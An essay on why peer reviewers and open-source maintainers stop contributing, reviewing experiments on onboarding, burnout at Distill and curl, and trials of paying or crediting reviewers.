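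Helping newcomers find something to do also failed to bring more of them back in a large Wikipedia experiment. Warncke-Wang and colleagues tested a homepage that offered beginners easy tasks on topics they liked, a help section and a mentor. They randomly gave it to about 80% of 244,060 new accounts on 27 Wikipedias between February and May 2021. Newcomers who got the homepage were slightly more likely to make a first edit, but no more likely to return on another day within two weeks. The suggested tasks mostly replaced edits people would have made anyway.

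The homepage even did some harm. About a quarter of newcomers were in the middle of an edit when they registered, and the invitation to look at the homepage seems to have distracted them from finishing it. The team later changed the design to let them save their edit first. A journal could make the same mistake by sending a long guide and a training video to a new reviewer who just wants to read the paper.

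Enjoying the introduction isn't enough to keep people either. According to the Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia*, newcomers loved a tutorial that taught editing as a game, but in a randomised experiment it didn't affect how much they contributed afterwards. A journal that asks new reviewers whether its guide was helpful may therefore learn little about whether they will review again.

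The awards, barnstars and thanks may have worked better than the welcome messages and the tutorial because they recognised something a person had already done. But the experiments also involved different people. Gallus chose from newcomers who had kept editing for several days, while the French messages went to new accounts in general, including people who may never have planned to contribute. Someone who has just spent five hours on a review is more like Gallus's newcomers.

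### What open-source beginners report

Open-source projects lose many people after one contribution. Warncke-Wang and colleagues describe research in which one-time contributors said they couldn't find anything else to work on and didn't understand how the project handled contributions. Steinmacher and colleagues found that beginners had trouble finding a mentor or getting answers to their questions, and recommended that projects answer newcomers quickly.

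This advice is reasonable, but it rests mainly on what people said had held them back, and people who leave for lack of time may still remember an unanswered question. It has some support from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, where praise and immediate feedback strongly affected whether newcomers stayed. Among teams mapping areas for humanitarian work, getting more people to take part didn't necessarily mean that more of them stayed. The teams with better retention had an organised way of bringing newcomers in and keeping them involved.

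### A better first review

None of these experiments involved peer reviewers, so what follows is inference. It is cheap enough to try anyway.

A first review should be a bounded task, such as checking a single proof, and the editor should say roughly how long it will take. The best evidence for starting small comes from Wikipedia's education programme, where students make simple corrections before attempting anything harder. These students did better work and stayed longer than similar newcomers, but students on a course differ from other volunteers in many ways. The homepage's easy tasks had no effect on retention, so the main benefit of a small first task may be that the reviewer finishes it.

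The editor should then reply within a day or two and mention something specific that was useful. This step has the strongest evidence, because the experiments with thanks and awards assigned people at random. But none of them varied how quickly the message came, so the case for replying quickly depends on the weaker evidence from open-source projects and OpenStreetMap.

Later, the editor should explain what the review changed. A note such as "Your counterexample led the authors to add an assumption to their second theorem" takes a minute to write, and the reviewer may otherwise never find out. A short explanation is even more important if the editor overruled the reviewer, because a reviewer who hears nothing is in much the same position as a newcomer whose edit was removed without explanation. No experiment has isolated the effect of this step, even on Wikipedia. Several of Gallus's winners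 wrote that they were happy someone had noticed their work, which is consistent with the idea that this kind of feedback encourages people to return, but doesn't test it.

Finally, the editor needs to invite the person again. Unlike Wikipedia's newcomers, who can return whenever they like, most reviewers have to wait for an invitation, so a journal can lose them by forgetting to ask. The next paper should be close to the reviewer's interests and arrive after a reasonable break. Fox and colleagues found that ecologists agreed to review less often when a journal had invited them many times in a year, though this too was only a correlation. A journal measuring its retention should leave out anyone it never invited again, because their absence doesn't show a lack of interest.

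The extra messages might take an editor 15 minutes per new reviewer, or ten hours a year for 40 new reviewers. If the messages raised the share who return from 50% to 60%, the journal would keep four more reviewers a year, with the editor spending two and a half hours for each one gained. That compares well with the work of finding four new people who understand the subject.

A small journal can't easily test whether telling new reviewers what became of their reports makes them more likely to review again. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 50% to 60%, an experiment needs about 385 new reviewers in each group, which would take a journal with 40 a year about 19 years. A conference the size of ICLR could probably do it in two annual cycles, by giving this information to a random half of its new reviewers and counting how many in each half agree to review the next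 year.

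## Why do experienced maintainers and reviewers stop?

Keeping experienced reviewers can enlarge a reviewer pool more than keeping first-timers does. Some of the most useful evidence on why experienced people leave comes from open-source projects, which depend heavily on maintainers, the people who review and merge other contributors' changes.

### What people say when they leave

For *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?* (FLOSS is free/libre open-source software), Miller, Widder and colleagues contacted 702 programmers whose activity on GitHub had dropped sharply. Each had made at least 100 changes in each of three consecutive six-month periods, then no more than five in the next. The researchers asked one open question about why they had cut back, and 151 people gave valid answers. The table shows the main reasons, and people could give more than one.

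| Reason for stopping | People | Share of the 151 |
|---|---|---|
| New job that doesn't support open source | 37 | 25% |
| Changed role or project | 25 | 17% |
| Lost interest in open source | 24 | 16% |
| No time, for personal reasons | 23 | 15% |
| Left a job where they contributed | 16 | 11% |
| Lack of peer support | 16 | 11% |
| No time because of a new job | 15 | 10% |
| No time, no reason given | 15 | 10% |
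| Left the school or university where they contributed | 12 | 8% |
| No time while studying | 12 | 8% |
| No time because of an existing job | 10 | 7% |
| Too much coding at work | 4 | 3% |

About 70% gave at least one reason related to work or study, and the personal reasons often involved marriage or children. By their own account, people therefore leave far more often because their job or life stage changes than because they lose interest.

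The researchers had no category for overload or hostility. Overloaded people might appear under lack of peer support, too much coding at work, or a lack of time that they blamed on an existing job or didn't explain. At most 30% of respondents gave any of these reasons. But the survey probably misses some overload, because the researchers looked for people who stopped suddenly, and a tired maintainer may fade out over several years. Some respondents may also have said they changed jobs because that was easier than telling a stranger they couldn't stand the work any more.

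Miller and colleagues checked the answers against people's CVs. They compared 103 people who had quit with 103 who had also been active for 18 months but carried on. Among people who contributed mostly on nights and weekends, those who had started or left a job or course in the past year had about 2.5 times the risk of quitting. For people who contributed mostly during office hours, the figure was about 1.4, though the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

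More active contributors were less likely to quit, so a heavy workload evidently doesn't drive everyone away. But people who enjoy the work probably also take on more of it, which means this finding doesn't justify giving a busy reviewer another paper.

Research software is a closer comparison with peer review, because contributors need scientific knowledge as well as programming skill. According to *How to Sustain a Scientific Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024), people left the astronomy project Astropy mostly because their work had changed focus or because they lacked the required background. Some left over conflicts. One core contributor said that newcomers need at least six months before they can work at an expert level, so an expert who leaves can take a long time to replace.

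Many people who stop come back. *Myth* (2024) describes research on 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break, and 45% stopped completely for a year or more. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) found that some developers who seem to have left have only stopped writing code for a while and still do other work for the project. A journal editor should therefore keep in touch with a reviewer who has just changed jobs or had a child, and ask again in a year.

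### How few people do most of the work

A departure does more damage when nobody else can do the same work. Programmers use the term "truck factor" for the smallest number of people whose loss would put a project in serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular GitHub projects by finding the smallest group of people who were the main contributors to at least half the files. The truck factor was one in 57% of projects and two in another 25%.

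In 315 projects (16%), everyone in this key group left at some point, meaning they made no further changes for at least a year. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because someone new took over, and in 86% of those, one person was enough. Avelino and colleagues excluded projects whose owners had labelled them as unmaintained, so the true survival rate may be lower. Some of the projects that did not survive may simply have been finished.

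Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the people who had taken over. They had stepped in mainly because they used the software themselves, and their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. A journal's next editor is probably already one of its regular authors or reviewers, and will find it easier to take over if the current editor has shared the passwords and explained the unfinished cases.

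Having a second key developer protected projects less than one might expect. By a rough calculation from these figures, about 19% of projects with one key developer lost that person, while 13% of projects with two or more lost all of them. If each developer had a 19% chance of leaving, independently of the others, a project with two would have only about a 4% chance of losing both. The comparison is imprecise because the number of key developers on a project changes over time. But colleagues may leave for the same reason, such as the project becoming obsolete, and the first departure leaves more work for whoever remains.

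Journals also rely on a minority of researchers. *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature* (Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues, 2016) estimated that 20% of researchers wrote between 69% and 94% of biomedical reviews in 2015. The busiest 5% of reviewers contributed 18.9 million of the 63.4 million hours spent reviewing. Given about 1.8 million reviewers, that is roughly 210 hours for each of the busiest, or more than five working weeks, compared with about 26 hours for each of the others.

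These numbers are estimates from a model, and the range is wide because it covers different assumptions about who could have reviewed. Counting every co-author includes many students whom no editor would have asked. The model also relied on data from Publons, a website where reviewers mostly reported their own reviews, and its users may not be typical reviewers.

Journal records show a similar imbalance. Petchey, Fox and Haddon (2014), in *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities*, compared how many reviews each researcher wrote for four ecology journals with how many their own papers required. Depending on the assumptions, 12% to 44% of researchers wrote more than twice their share, and 20% to 52% wrote less than half of it. Some who wrote few reviews may have been reviewing for other journals.

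Kovanis and colleagues estimated that biomedicine had between 15% and 249% more potential reviewers than it needed, so editors could have reduced the load on the busiest by asking other people. A small speciality has fewer spare reviewers. Suppose 15 specialists write 45 reviews a year, and three of them write 27. If those three leave, the other 12 have to average 3.75 reviews each instead of 1.5, and some of them may then leave as well.

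### Distill: editors who did too much

Distill was an online machine-learning journal that published interactive articles and took unusual care over explanation and design. In July 2021 its volunteer editors suspended it for a year, with the option of extending the break indefinitely. Several of them had burned out, for reasons they explained in Distill (2021).

The editors had set themselves a standard they couldn't keep up. With early articles, an editor often spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams, writing and structure, on top of a regular job. In that time, the editor could have done ten five-hour reviews or written a short article. The editors later cut back, but every article still took a lot of work, and they never settled how much help they owed an author. They constantly felt they were falling short.

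Distill's editors also had conflicting goals. An editor might mentor an author for weeks and then have to decide whether to reject the article. Some authors offered co-authorship in return for the help, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the paper independently. Passing the decision to a colleague didn't entirely solve this, because critics already complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors.

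The field's small size made these conflicts worse. In Distill (2018), the editors described bringing in independent acting editors because so many people in the community knew each other, and they expected the problem to ease as the team grew. But by 2021 they were holding back some of their own articles, which they believed readers would value, to avoid looking corrupt.

The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose. They had hoped that a formal journal would persuade universities to take interactive articles seriously, but concluded that open-minded institutions did so anyway and conservative ones were not persuaded. It is hard to say how much of the burnout came from this disappointment rather than the hours. The editors mentioned that reviewers had put far more effort into Distill's discussion articles, where they felt their work mattered to the community, so long hours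 were probably not the whole problem.

Distill's editors considered handing the journal to someone else but felt protective of its unusual style. They also worried that running Distill half-heartedly would discourage others from starting something better.

Editors may burn out before reviewers do. A reviewer can decline a paper and is mostly finished after sending a report, but an editor is responsible for the paper until the decision and handles every refusal. The Alignment Journal's April plan included pay for reviewers but not for action editors, and its long informal discussions could easily lead a conscientious editor into the kind of mentoring done at Distill.

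### curl: from bad reports to too many good ones

curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, installed in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time with money from customers, but membership of the small team that assesses security reports is unpaid. In September 2025 that team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. (A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws.)

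Since 2019 the project had offered a bug bounty, a cash reward for each confirmed flaw, and had paid over $100,000 for 87 flaws. For years more than 15% of reports were real. In 2025 this fell below 5%, as people submitted convincing AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. The team ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. It also moved reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, but found GitHub's tools inadequate and moved back in March.

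The worthless reports stopped. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, but the number of reports had also doubled. At the 2025 rates, the team confirmed at most one flaw about every six weeks. With seven reports a week and 15% confirmed, it would confirm about one a week. Maintainers can close a false report once they have disproved it, but a real one also needs a fix, an investigation of when the flaw first appeared, and a public advisory.

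Ending the bounty may have removed the incentive to send rubbish, but the AI tools were improving at the same time, so the reports might have become better and more numerous anyway.

By May the project was getting more than one report a day. In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all day on them and that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time. He was also worried about his teammates. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), he announced that the team would accept no vulnerability reports in July, and delayed the next release by two weeks.

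Three weeks after the form reopened following the break, reports were only trickling in (Stenberg, *Daniel's week, August 23, 2026*). But by mid-September the project had published 45 vulnerabilities that year and had at least 20 more waiting, together well above the 55 the team had projected in May for the whole year (Stenberg, *Daniel's week, September 18, 2026*). In October, about ten new reports a day arrived for several days in a row.

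One member, Daniel Gustafsson, had by then stepped down (Stenberg, *Daniel's week, October 16, 2026*), perhaps for unrelated reasons, leaving six. Although 1,545 people have contributed code to curl (Stenberg, 2026, *The 2026 curl team*), very few have both the knowledge and the trust needed to assess a secret security flaw, and some of those invited to join the team say no.

That month the team also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, or proposed code changes, because many were sending AI-assisted changes that they didn't seem to understand (Stenberg, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*). On 26 October it began handling vulnerability reports of low and medium severity in public, so that anyone could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg admits that this won't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit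 a flaw, but he hopes that more people will share the work.

It is too early to know whether they will. Meanwhile, on 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined reported 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email, all but one rated low (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

A journal faces a similar risk. Desk rejection protects reviewers from bad AI-written papers, but it does nothing about a flood of competent ones.

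### Which remedies help?

A cap on requests protects the busiest reviewers, but someone else has to do the work. In the invented field from earlier, with 100 reviewers and 600 reviews a year, if 20 people wrote 70% of the reviews, they would write 21 each. A cap of ten each would move 220 reviews to the other 80 people, raising their load from 2.25 each to five. That seems fair if they are qualified. In a speciality with only five eligible people, the same cap might leave a paper without a reviewer.

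The evidence for capping review invitations is only suggestive. For example, Fox and colleagues found that repeat invitations correlate with refusals. A cap at one journal also doesn't stop requests from others. Limiting submitters, as curl did, reduces the amount of work coming in, but curl introduced its limit too recently to judge the effect. A journal could similarly limit how many papers an author has under review at once.

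Research on breaks indirectly supports rotation, in which people take turns being on duty, since core developers take breaks anyway. If a break is planned, the editor at least knows when to expect the person back. curl's July pause is a single case with no comparison, but it suggests that a project can close for a month without disaster. A journal could do the same with less risk, because checking a theorem is rarely as urgent as fixing a security flaw can be.

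Fixed terms give a tired editor a respectable way to leave, and make the journal look for a successor while the old editor can still train them. The argument for fixed terms here is mostly common sense, but the time lost to training is easier to estimate. If a new editor needs six months to become expert, as Astropy's newcomers do, learning takes up a quarter of a two-year term but an eighth of a four-year one. Small fields should probably choose longer terms and let people take a few months off.

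Shared editing has better evidence. Avelino and colleagues found that projects with more than one key person were somewhat less likely to lose everyone, and that one newcomer could often revive a project. This is only an association. Distill had several editors and they burned out together, so a second editor has to take over some of the work, not just raise the standard. The two could agree to limit the hours they spend on each paper, and one could advise the author while the other makes the decision.

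Paid administrative staff can usefully handle reminders, payments and formatting. But the work that exhausted Distill's editors and curl's maintainers mostly required expertise, and Stenberg wanted companies to fund more developers. Experts may also respond better to invitations from an editor, so a journal that can afford only a little help could have an assistant chase late reports while the editor keeps writing the invitations.

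## Do payment and public credit help, or do they displace goodwill?

Besides hiring assistants, a journal with spare money can pay its reviewers, as the Alignment Journal does. Most people would expect a fee to make experts more willing to review, but others have long argued that it can make them less willing, because people who review out of interest or duty may feel less of either once they are offered money.

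### The crowding-out argument

Social scientists use the term "crowding out" for the weakening of an intrinsic motive by an outside reward. Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, popularized the idea in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He compared Britain, where people gave blood for free, with the United States, where many sold it, and argued that a market in blood discourages donors and attracts sellers who have a reason to hide an illness. The next year, the psychologist Edward Deci reported that students who had earned money for solving puzzles spent less of their free time on them after the payments stopped.

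Payment could weaken goodwill in several ways. A fee may turn a favour into a transaction, so that a reviewer asks whether $100 is worth five hours. It may also hide generosity, since an editor can't tell whether a paid reviewer is public-spirited or wants the money. And people may enjoy the work less if they feel a reward is meant to control them.

Payment can crowd out goodwill even when it produces more reviews overall. Suppose 64 of 100 people would review for free. A fee puts off six of them and attracts 14 others, so 72 agree. If the fee later ends and the six don't come back, only 58 will agree. To detect crowding out, researchers need to see what people do after payment stops, or whether their reviews get worse while it continues.

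### Four groups of economists

The best test on real reviewers is an experiment by Chetty and colleagues at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Between February 2010 and October 2011, the journal sent 3,397 invitations to 2,061 people, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Editors chose reviewers without seeing their group assignments. Deadlines ran from the date of the invitation, so nobody gained time by replying slowly, and reviewers who hadn't sent a report got a reminder a week before it was due.

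One group of reviewers had the journal's usual deadline of 45 days. Another had 28 days. A third had 28 days and was offered a $100 Amazon gift card for meeting the deadline. The last had 45 days but learned that the journal would publish each reviewer's turnaround time by name at the end of the year. The table covers the 2,423 invitations sent while the gift card was on offer.

| Group | Agreed to review | Median time to report |
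|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 67.6% | 48 days |
| Four weeks | 64.1% | 36 days |
| Four weeks and $100 | 72.0% | 28 days |
| Six weeks and public posting | 61.1% | About 46 days, after adjustment |

The shorter deadline was the most cost-effective measure. It cut the median review time by 12 days, cost nothing, and had no clear effect on how many people agreed to review. Reviewers faced no penalty for missing the deadline, so shortening it probably worked by changing when they got round to the paper. Nearly a quarter of reports arrived in the week between the reminder and the deadline, and the shorter deadline made that week come earlier.

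Adding $100 cut another eight days from the review time and raised the acceptance rate by eight percentage points. Of those who agreed, 66% sent a report within four weeks, compared with 36% of people who had the same deadline but no payment. The offer may have attracted some people who were fast anyway, but that can explain only a small part of the difference. Even if all the extra people who accepted had been the fastest in the group, 61% of the others would still have met the deadline.

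The payments were also fairly cheap. The journal paid only reviewers who met the deadline, so it spent about $66 for each person who agreed to review, or roughly $8 for each day saved. It emailed the gift card within a day and required no paperwork. A journal that makes reviewers fill in tax forms and wait three months may get less for the same amount.

Public posting worked less well, cutting the median time by only 2.3 days. The reduction was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for slightly slower people having agreed to review. The policy also put some people off. One reviewer withdrew after learning of it, despite being happy to review on time without it. Chetty and colleagues suggest that the most diligent reviewers may worry most about their reputation and so be the first to decline.

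Seniority made a large difference. Among reviewers offered money, 78% of those without tenure (a permanent university post) met the deadline, compared with 58% of those with tenure. Untenured reviewers also responded more to the shorter deadline alone. Public posting had almost no effect on them but made tenured reviewers noticeably faster. This is probably because junior economists already want to impress editors, who are often senior in their field, while tenured professors face few consequences for being late until their colleagues can see it.

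None of the treatments changed how often editors followed a reviewer's recommendation. However, reports in the cash and public posting groups were about 100 words, or 11%, shorter. Reviewers in a hurry may have left out useful advice, or only padding. The four-week deadline alone did not shorten reports, so a journal that cares more about detail than speed could set the deadline without offering the bonus.

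### After the cash stopped

On 9 May 2011 the researchers stopped the payments but kept the other groups going for almost six months. If the money had crowded out goodwill, people from the cash group should have become slower or less willing to review than people who had never been offered money. Their acceptance rate fell back to 64.1%, almost the same as the four-week group's 65.4% over the same months. They also slowed down, but were no slower than the four-week group and possibly a little faster.

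This is good evidence against lasting harm from a small, short-lived payment. About 47% of the people in the cash group who agreed to review after May had never seen the offer because they had not been invited earlier, but the results were very similar without them. Chetty and colleagues also found no sign that the treatments had affected reviewing at 20 related journals. They mention similar findings from a study of blood donors, which casts some doubt on Titmuss's original example.

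The experiment is weaker evidence of what would happen if a whole field began to pay. Most reviewers received only one or two invitations, so few had time to get used to the money. Some economics journals, including the *American Economic Review*, already paid, and payment may bother economists less than it would philosophers. Goodwill also depends partly on what other venues do. If most alignment venues paid, a researcher might reasonably start to refuse the ones that didn't, and an experiment that pays a quarter of one journal's reviewers could not detect this.

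### $250 at a medical journal

A more recent trial found a smaller effect from a larger payment. Cotton, Alam and colleagues tested a $250 offer at *Critical Care Medicine* between September 2023 and March 2024 (*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*). Invitations included the offer during alternating two-week blocks, which is nearly as good as random assignment if nothing else differed between the blocks.

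When invitations offered payment, 206 of 414 led to a review (49.8%), compared with 127 of 301 without the offer (42.2%). Paid reviewers took a median of 11 days and unpaid reviewers 12. Invitees accepted 52.7% of paid invitations and 47.8% of unpaid ones, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Of those who accepted, 94% of paid reviewers delivered a review, compared with 88% of unpaid reviewers. Payment therefore seems to have helped a little at both stages. It made a bigger difference to punctuality. About 42% of paid invitations produced a review within two weeks, compared with about 32% of unpaid ones, according to NeuroDojo's *A second test of paid peer review* (2025).

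The overall effect is uncertain. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a summary of the trial by Cotton and colleagues, gives an odds ratio of 1.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.84. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the true benefit could be close to zero or about twice as large as estimated. The review rate also evidently varies for reasons unrelated to pay. The trial's planning figures, reported in *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025), show that 54% of the journal's invitations led to a review in the first half of 2023, before anyone was offered money, which is higher than either rate in the trial. The trial covered only original research papers, which may explain some of the gap.

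Most of the money went to people who would have reviewed anyway. At the rate for unpaid invitations, 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews. The journal paid $51,500 and got 206, so the 31 extra reviews cost about $1,600 each. Sending 74 more unpaid invitations would also have produced 206 reviews, so the journal paid about $700 for each invitation it avoided sending.

For a journal with thousands of potential reviewers, that is a bad deal. In an interview in *Peer review in the spotlight* (Chagas, 2025), Cotton said the benefits were probably too small to justify the cost at most journals, though payment might be useful in a crisis such as a pandemic. But a speciality with 15 experts may not have 74 more people to invite, or even one. An editor in that field needs the hesitant reviewer to accept, and $1,600 for an extra review might be reasonable if the paper matters. Many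 people also support payment because they think it is fair to pay for skilled work, and the trial did not test whether payment is fair.

### A contracted pool of biologists

*Biology Open*, a journal from the nonprofit Company of Biologists, reports much stronger results. It recruits reviewers and has them sign a contract before they see any paper. According to the journal's *Fast & Fair peer review*, reviewers answer an invitation within one business day, deliver the report within four more, and earn £220 per manuscript.

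The journal piloted this from July to December 2024, with 80 reviewers and about 20 manuscripts. According to the European Association of Science Editors' *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?*, some reviewers were freelancers paid per manuscript, while others received a retainer of £600 a quarter and had to review up to three manuscripts if asked. The journal made the system its default in 2025.

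Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives the 2025 results of the journal's paid model. Contracted reviewers accepted 67% of invitations, compared with 23% for reviewers under the conventional system. Among contracted reviewers, 13% did not reply, compared with 39% of the others. Of those who accepted, 98% of contracted reviewers finished, compared with 87% of the others. The average time to a first decision was 5.5 working days instead of 37.7.

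These figures can't show what the £220 achieved, because the journal didn't assign papers or reviewers at random. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explains that some papers still went to conventional review because no contracted reviewer had the right expertise. Editors would have had trouble finding reviewers for many of these under any system. Others came from sister journals that had rejected them, and the new scheme didn't allow the journal to send them back to their original reviewers, who had no contract.

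The bigger problem is that everyone in the pool had already said yes once. Suppose a third of biologists would accept 67% of requests for a quick review, with or without a fee, and the rest would accept only 1%. An editor who writes to all of them would get an acceptance rate of 23%, but one who first finds the willing third and writes only to them would get 67%. Selection alone would then produce the whole gap, with the fee having no effect on anyone's decision. The true explanation is probably a mixture of selection and payment, since the fee must have helped to fill the pool, and a contract with a five-day timetable is bound to attract people who work quickly.

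A fairer test would recruit two pools of reviewers on otherwise identical terms and pay only one. If the unpaid pool did nearly as well, small fields could get most of the benefit at almost no cost by asking reviewers in January how many papers they could take that year and on which subjects.

The next table shows how many invitations an editor needs to send to get three finished reviews, based on each of the three sets of results. The economics figures are based on the assumption that 93.7% of those who agreed in each group delivered a report, which was the average across all four groups while the cash was on offer.

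| Journal and terms | Reviews per 100 invitations | Invitations per three reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, six weeks | 63 | 4.7 |
| Economics, four weeks | 60 | 5.0 |
| Economics, four weeks and $100 | 67 | 4.4 |
| Economics, six weeks and public posting | 57 | 5.2 |
| Critical care, unpaid | 42 | 7.1 |
| Critical care, $250 | 50 | 6.0 |
| Biology, conventional | 20 | 15.0 |
| Biology, contracted pool at £220 | 66 | 4.6 |

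In the two experiments, paying reviewers saved at most about one invitation for every three reviews. The contracted pool saved ten, but the biology journal still needed roughly as many invitations per review as the economics journal did without paying anyone. The biology row also leaves out the invitations to join the pool. If the journal had to write to 240 people to recruit 80, for example, it would save no invitations overall until the pool had done about 70 reviews.

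None of the trials compared different amounts of money, so they can't show whether the Alignment Journal's proposed fees, which are mostly higher, would have a larger effect. A $1,000 fee might persuade people whom $250 doesn't, but no fee may be enough for someone who has no free week before the deadline.

The biology pilot cost between £50,000 and £60,000, of which only £16,820 went to reviewers. The rest covered things like contracts, software and staff, and much of it was one-off. A critique on PREreview, a website where researchers review preprints, puts the continuing cost at perhaps £500 to £1,000 per article. Paying reviewers remains very rare, according to Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026), and *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) expresses doubt that the model scales. Part of its success may come from being unusual.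 Reviewers put a paid request with a tight deadline ahead of others, but that advantage would disappear if every request were paid.

Alignment journals could copy the reviewer pool more easily than the timetable. Four business days may be enough to assess a short biology experiment, but a long proof can take longer than that just to understand. The pool also has to include someone who knows each paper's subject, and *Biology Open*'s pool sometimes didn't, even though the journal recruits from all of biology.

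### Why did payment do harm in the laboratory?

The main evidence for crowding out in peer review comes from a game described in *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?* Bravo, Squazzoni and Takács recruited 136 students at the University of Brescia in November 2010. One player, representing an editor, received ten units of money and chose how much to invest in a second player, representing an author. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the author decided how much to return. A selfish author would return nothing, so a cautious editor would invest nothing, although both would be better off if they could trust each other.

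In most versions, a third player acted as the reviewer. The reviewer saw how the author had behaved in an earlier round and gave a negative, neutral or positive rating. The editor saw this rating before investing. Reviewers earned nothing, a fixed ten units, the same amount as the editor, or the same amount as the author.

| Reviewer's pay | Average investment | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer in the game | 3.22 | 2.00 |
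| Nothing | 5.07 | 6.87 |
| Fixed fee | 3.61 | 3.75 |
| Same as the editor | 5.21 | 6.42 |
| Same as the author | 4.50 | 4.75 |

Unpaid reviewers did much better than those paid a fixed fee. They gave a positive rating only when authors returned about a third of what they held, while fixed-fee reviewers accepted a quarter or less. Editors who relied on the stricter ratings invested more. Reviewers who shared the editor's earnings did almost as well as unpaid ones, though cooperation in their group fell in later rounds.

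The result is weak evidence about journals. Each version of the game used a single group of 27 or 28 students, who played with one another for 30 rounds. If one group started out suspicious, that suspicion could spread and look like an effect of the fee. The statistical tests compared individual players, which makes the results look more certain than they are with only five groups.

Rating another player also took almost no time or skill. Chetty and colleagues suggest this is why their own findings differ, since a real reviewer gives up hours to do the work, and money can compensate for that. Players in the game did almost no work that needed compensating, so a fee could have helped only by making them kinder, which it did not do.

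Bravo and colleagues also argue that only fixed fees are practical, because nobody can measure a review's value soon enough to base payment on it. *Biology Open* pays only for reviews that are prompt and good enough, so its fee isn't quite fixed. But the game does support advising editors never to let reviewers earn more when a paper succeeds. Reviewers gave lenient ratings when they shared the author's earnings, and any bonus tied to publication would create the same incentive.

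The field evidence is therefore more convincing than the game, at least for modest payments over a year or two. Nobody has followed paid reviewers for long enough to test whether payment does harm more gradually. Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, is certain that quality at *Biology Open* would decline as people got used to the money. That is a guess, but the journal's figures so far don't rule it out.

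### Credit with conditions

Bravo and colleagues recommend public credit instead of money, such as symbolic awards, reviewers' names printed in the papers they reviewed, and editorial board seats for the best reviewers. Credit costs little money, and people who can't legally accept payment can still accept credit. Whether it attracts reviewers seems to depend on how the journal offers it.

*Are non-monetary rewards effective in attracting peer reviewers?* (Zaharie and Seeber, 2018) studied 1,865 researchers in business and economics at Romanian universities. A journal emailed them asking them to join its pool of reviewers. Some emails offered no reward. Others promised to publish the reviewer's name and issue a certificate on request for joining the pool, for completing a review, or for reviewing well and often enough. When the credit depended on reviewing well and often enough, 60% fewer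 people were willing to join than when the journal offered nothing. The drop was especially large among men and among the most productive researchers.

Zaharie and Seeber attribute this to control. A journal that promises recognition for good reviews also signals that it will judge them, which may put off people who would have reviewed for pleasure. Simpler explanations are also possible. The email in this condition mentioned the quantity of reviews as well as their quality, so some people may have expected more work. The email also asked people to join a pool, not to review a particular paper, and many who decline to join a pool might still agree to review one paper.

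The German Wikipedia award had the opposite effect, and one likely reason is that its winners didn't know about it in advance. They received it as thanks for work they had already done, and nobody had to compete for it. An editor who plans to praise good reviews should therefore not promise the praise in the invitation.

Some reviewers' employers may also object to public credit. The offer to publish reviewers' names strongly discouraged researchers at private universities. Zaharie and Seeber had predicted this, reasoning that a published name shows an employer that its staff are spending time on other people's work. Some AI companies might object too, or they might welcome the publicity. The Alignment Journal, which names the reviewers of accepted papers by default, could ask reviewers whether they want to be named.

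### Who decides whether a review is good?

Paying for good reviews requires someone to recognise them. In 2022 NeurIPS invited authors, reviewers and area chairs to rate its reviews on a scale from 1 to 7, and 7,740 people gave 24,638 ratings to 9,870 reviews. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) analysed the results in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*.

As part of the study, the researchers ran a randomised experiment in which they lengthened ten real reviews without adding anything useful, for instance by copying in the paper's abstract or repeating the summary in other sections. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They then showed either the original or the padded version to 458 experienced reviewers and area chairs who hadn't seen it before. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher. Raters also scored them 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for how fully they covered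 the paper, though the criticisms were exactly the same.

This matters once payment depends on the rating, because reviewers will learn what earns a high one, and language models can turn a 300-word review into a 900-word one in seconds. The shorter reports in the economics experiment are also harder to interpret, because length is a poor measure of quality.

Authors are even worse judges of reviews. They rated reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, even after accounting for length and other people's opinions of the same reviews. A journal that let authors decide the bonus would be paying reviewers to write favorable reviews. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes releasing reviews in two stages and limiting the length of the first part. Authors would give their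 ratings before seeing the rest, so they couldn't use them to retaliate. This might work, but if the criticism comes in the second stage, authors never rate the most valuable part of the review.

Neutral raters can also be unreliable. When several people rated the same reviews, they disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. Still, ratings carry some information about quality. In an older study described by Goldberg and colleagues, medical editors rated reviews of an invented paper with known flaws, and they tended to give higher scores to reviews that caught more of the flaws.

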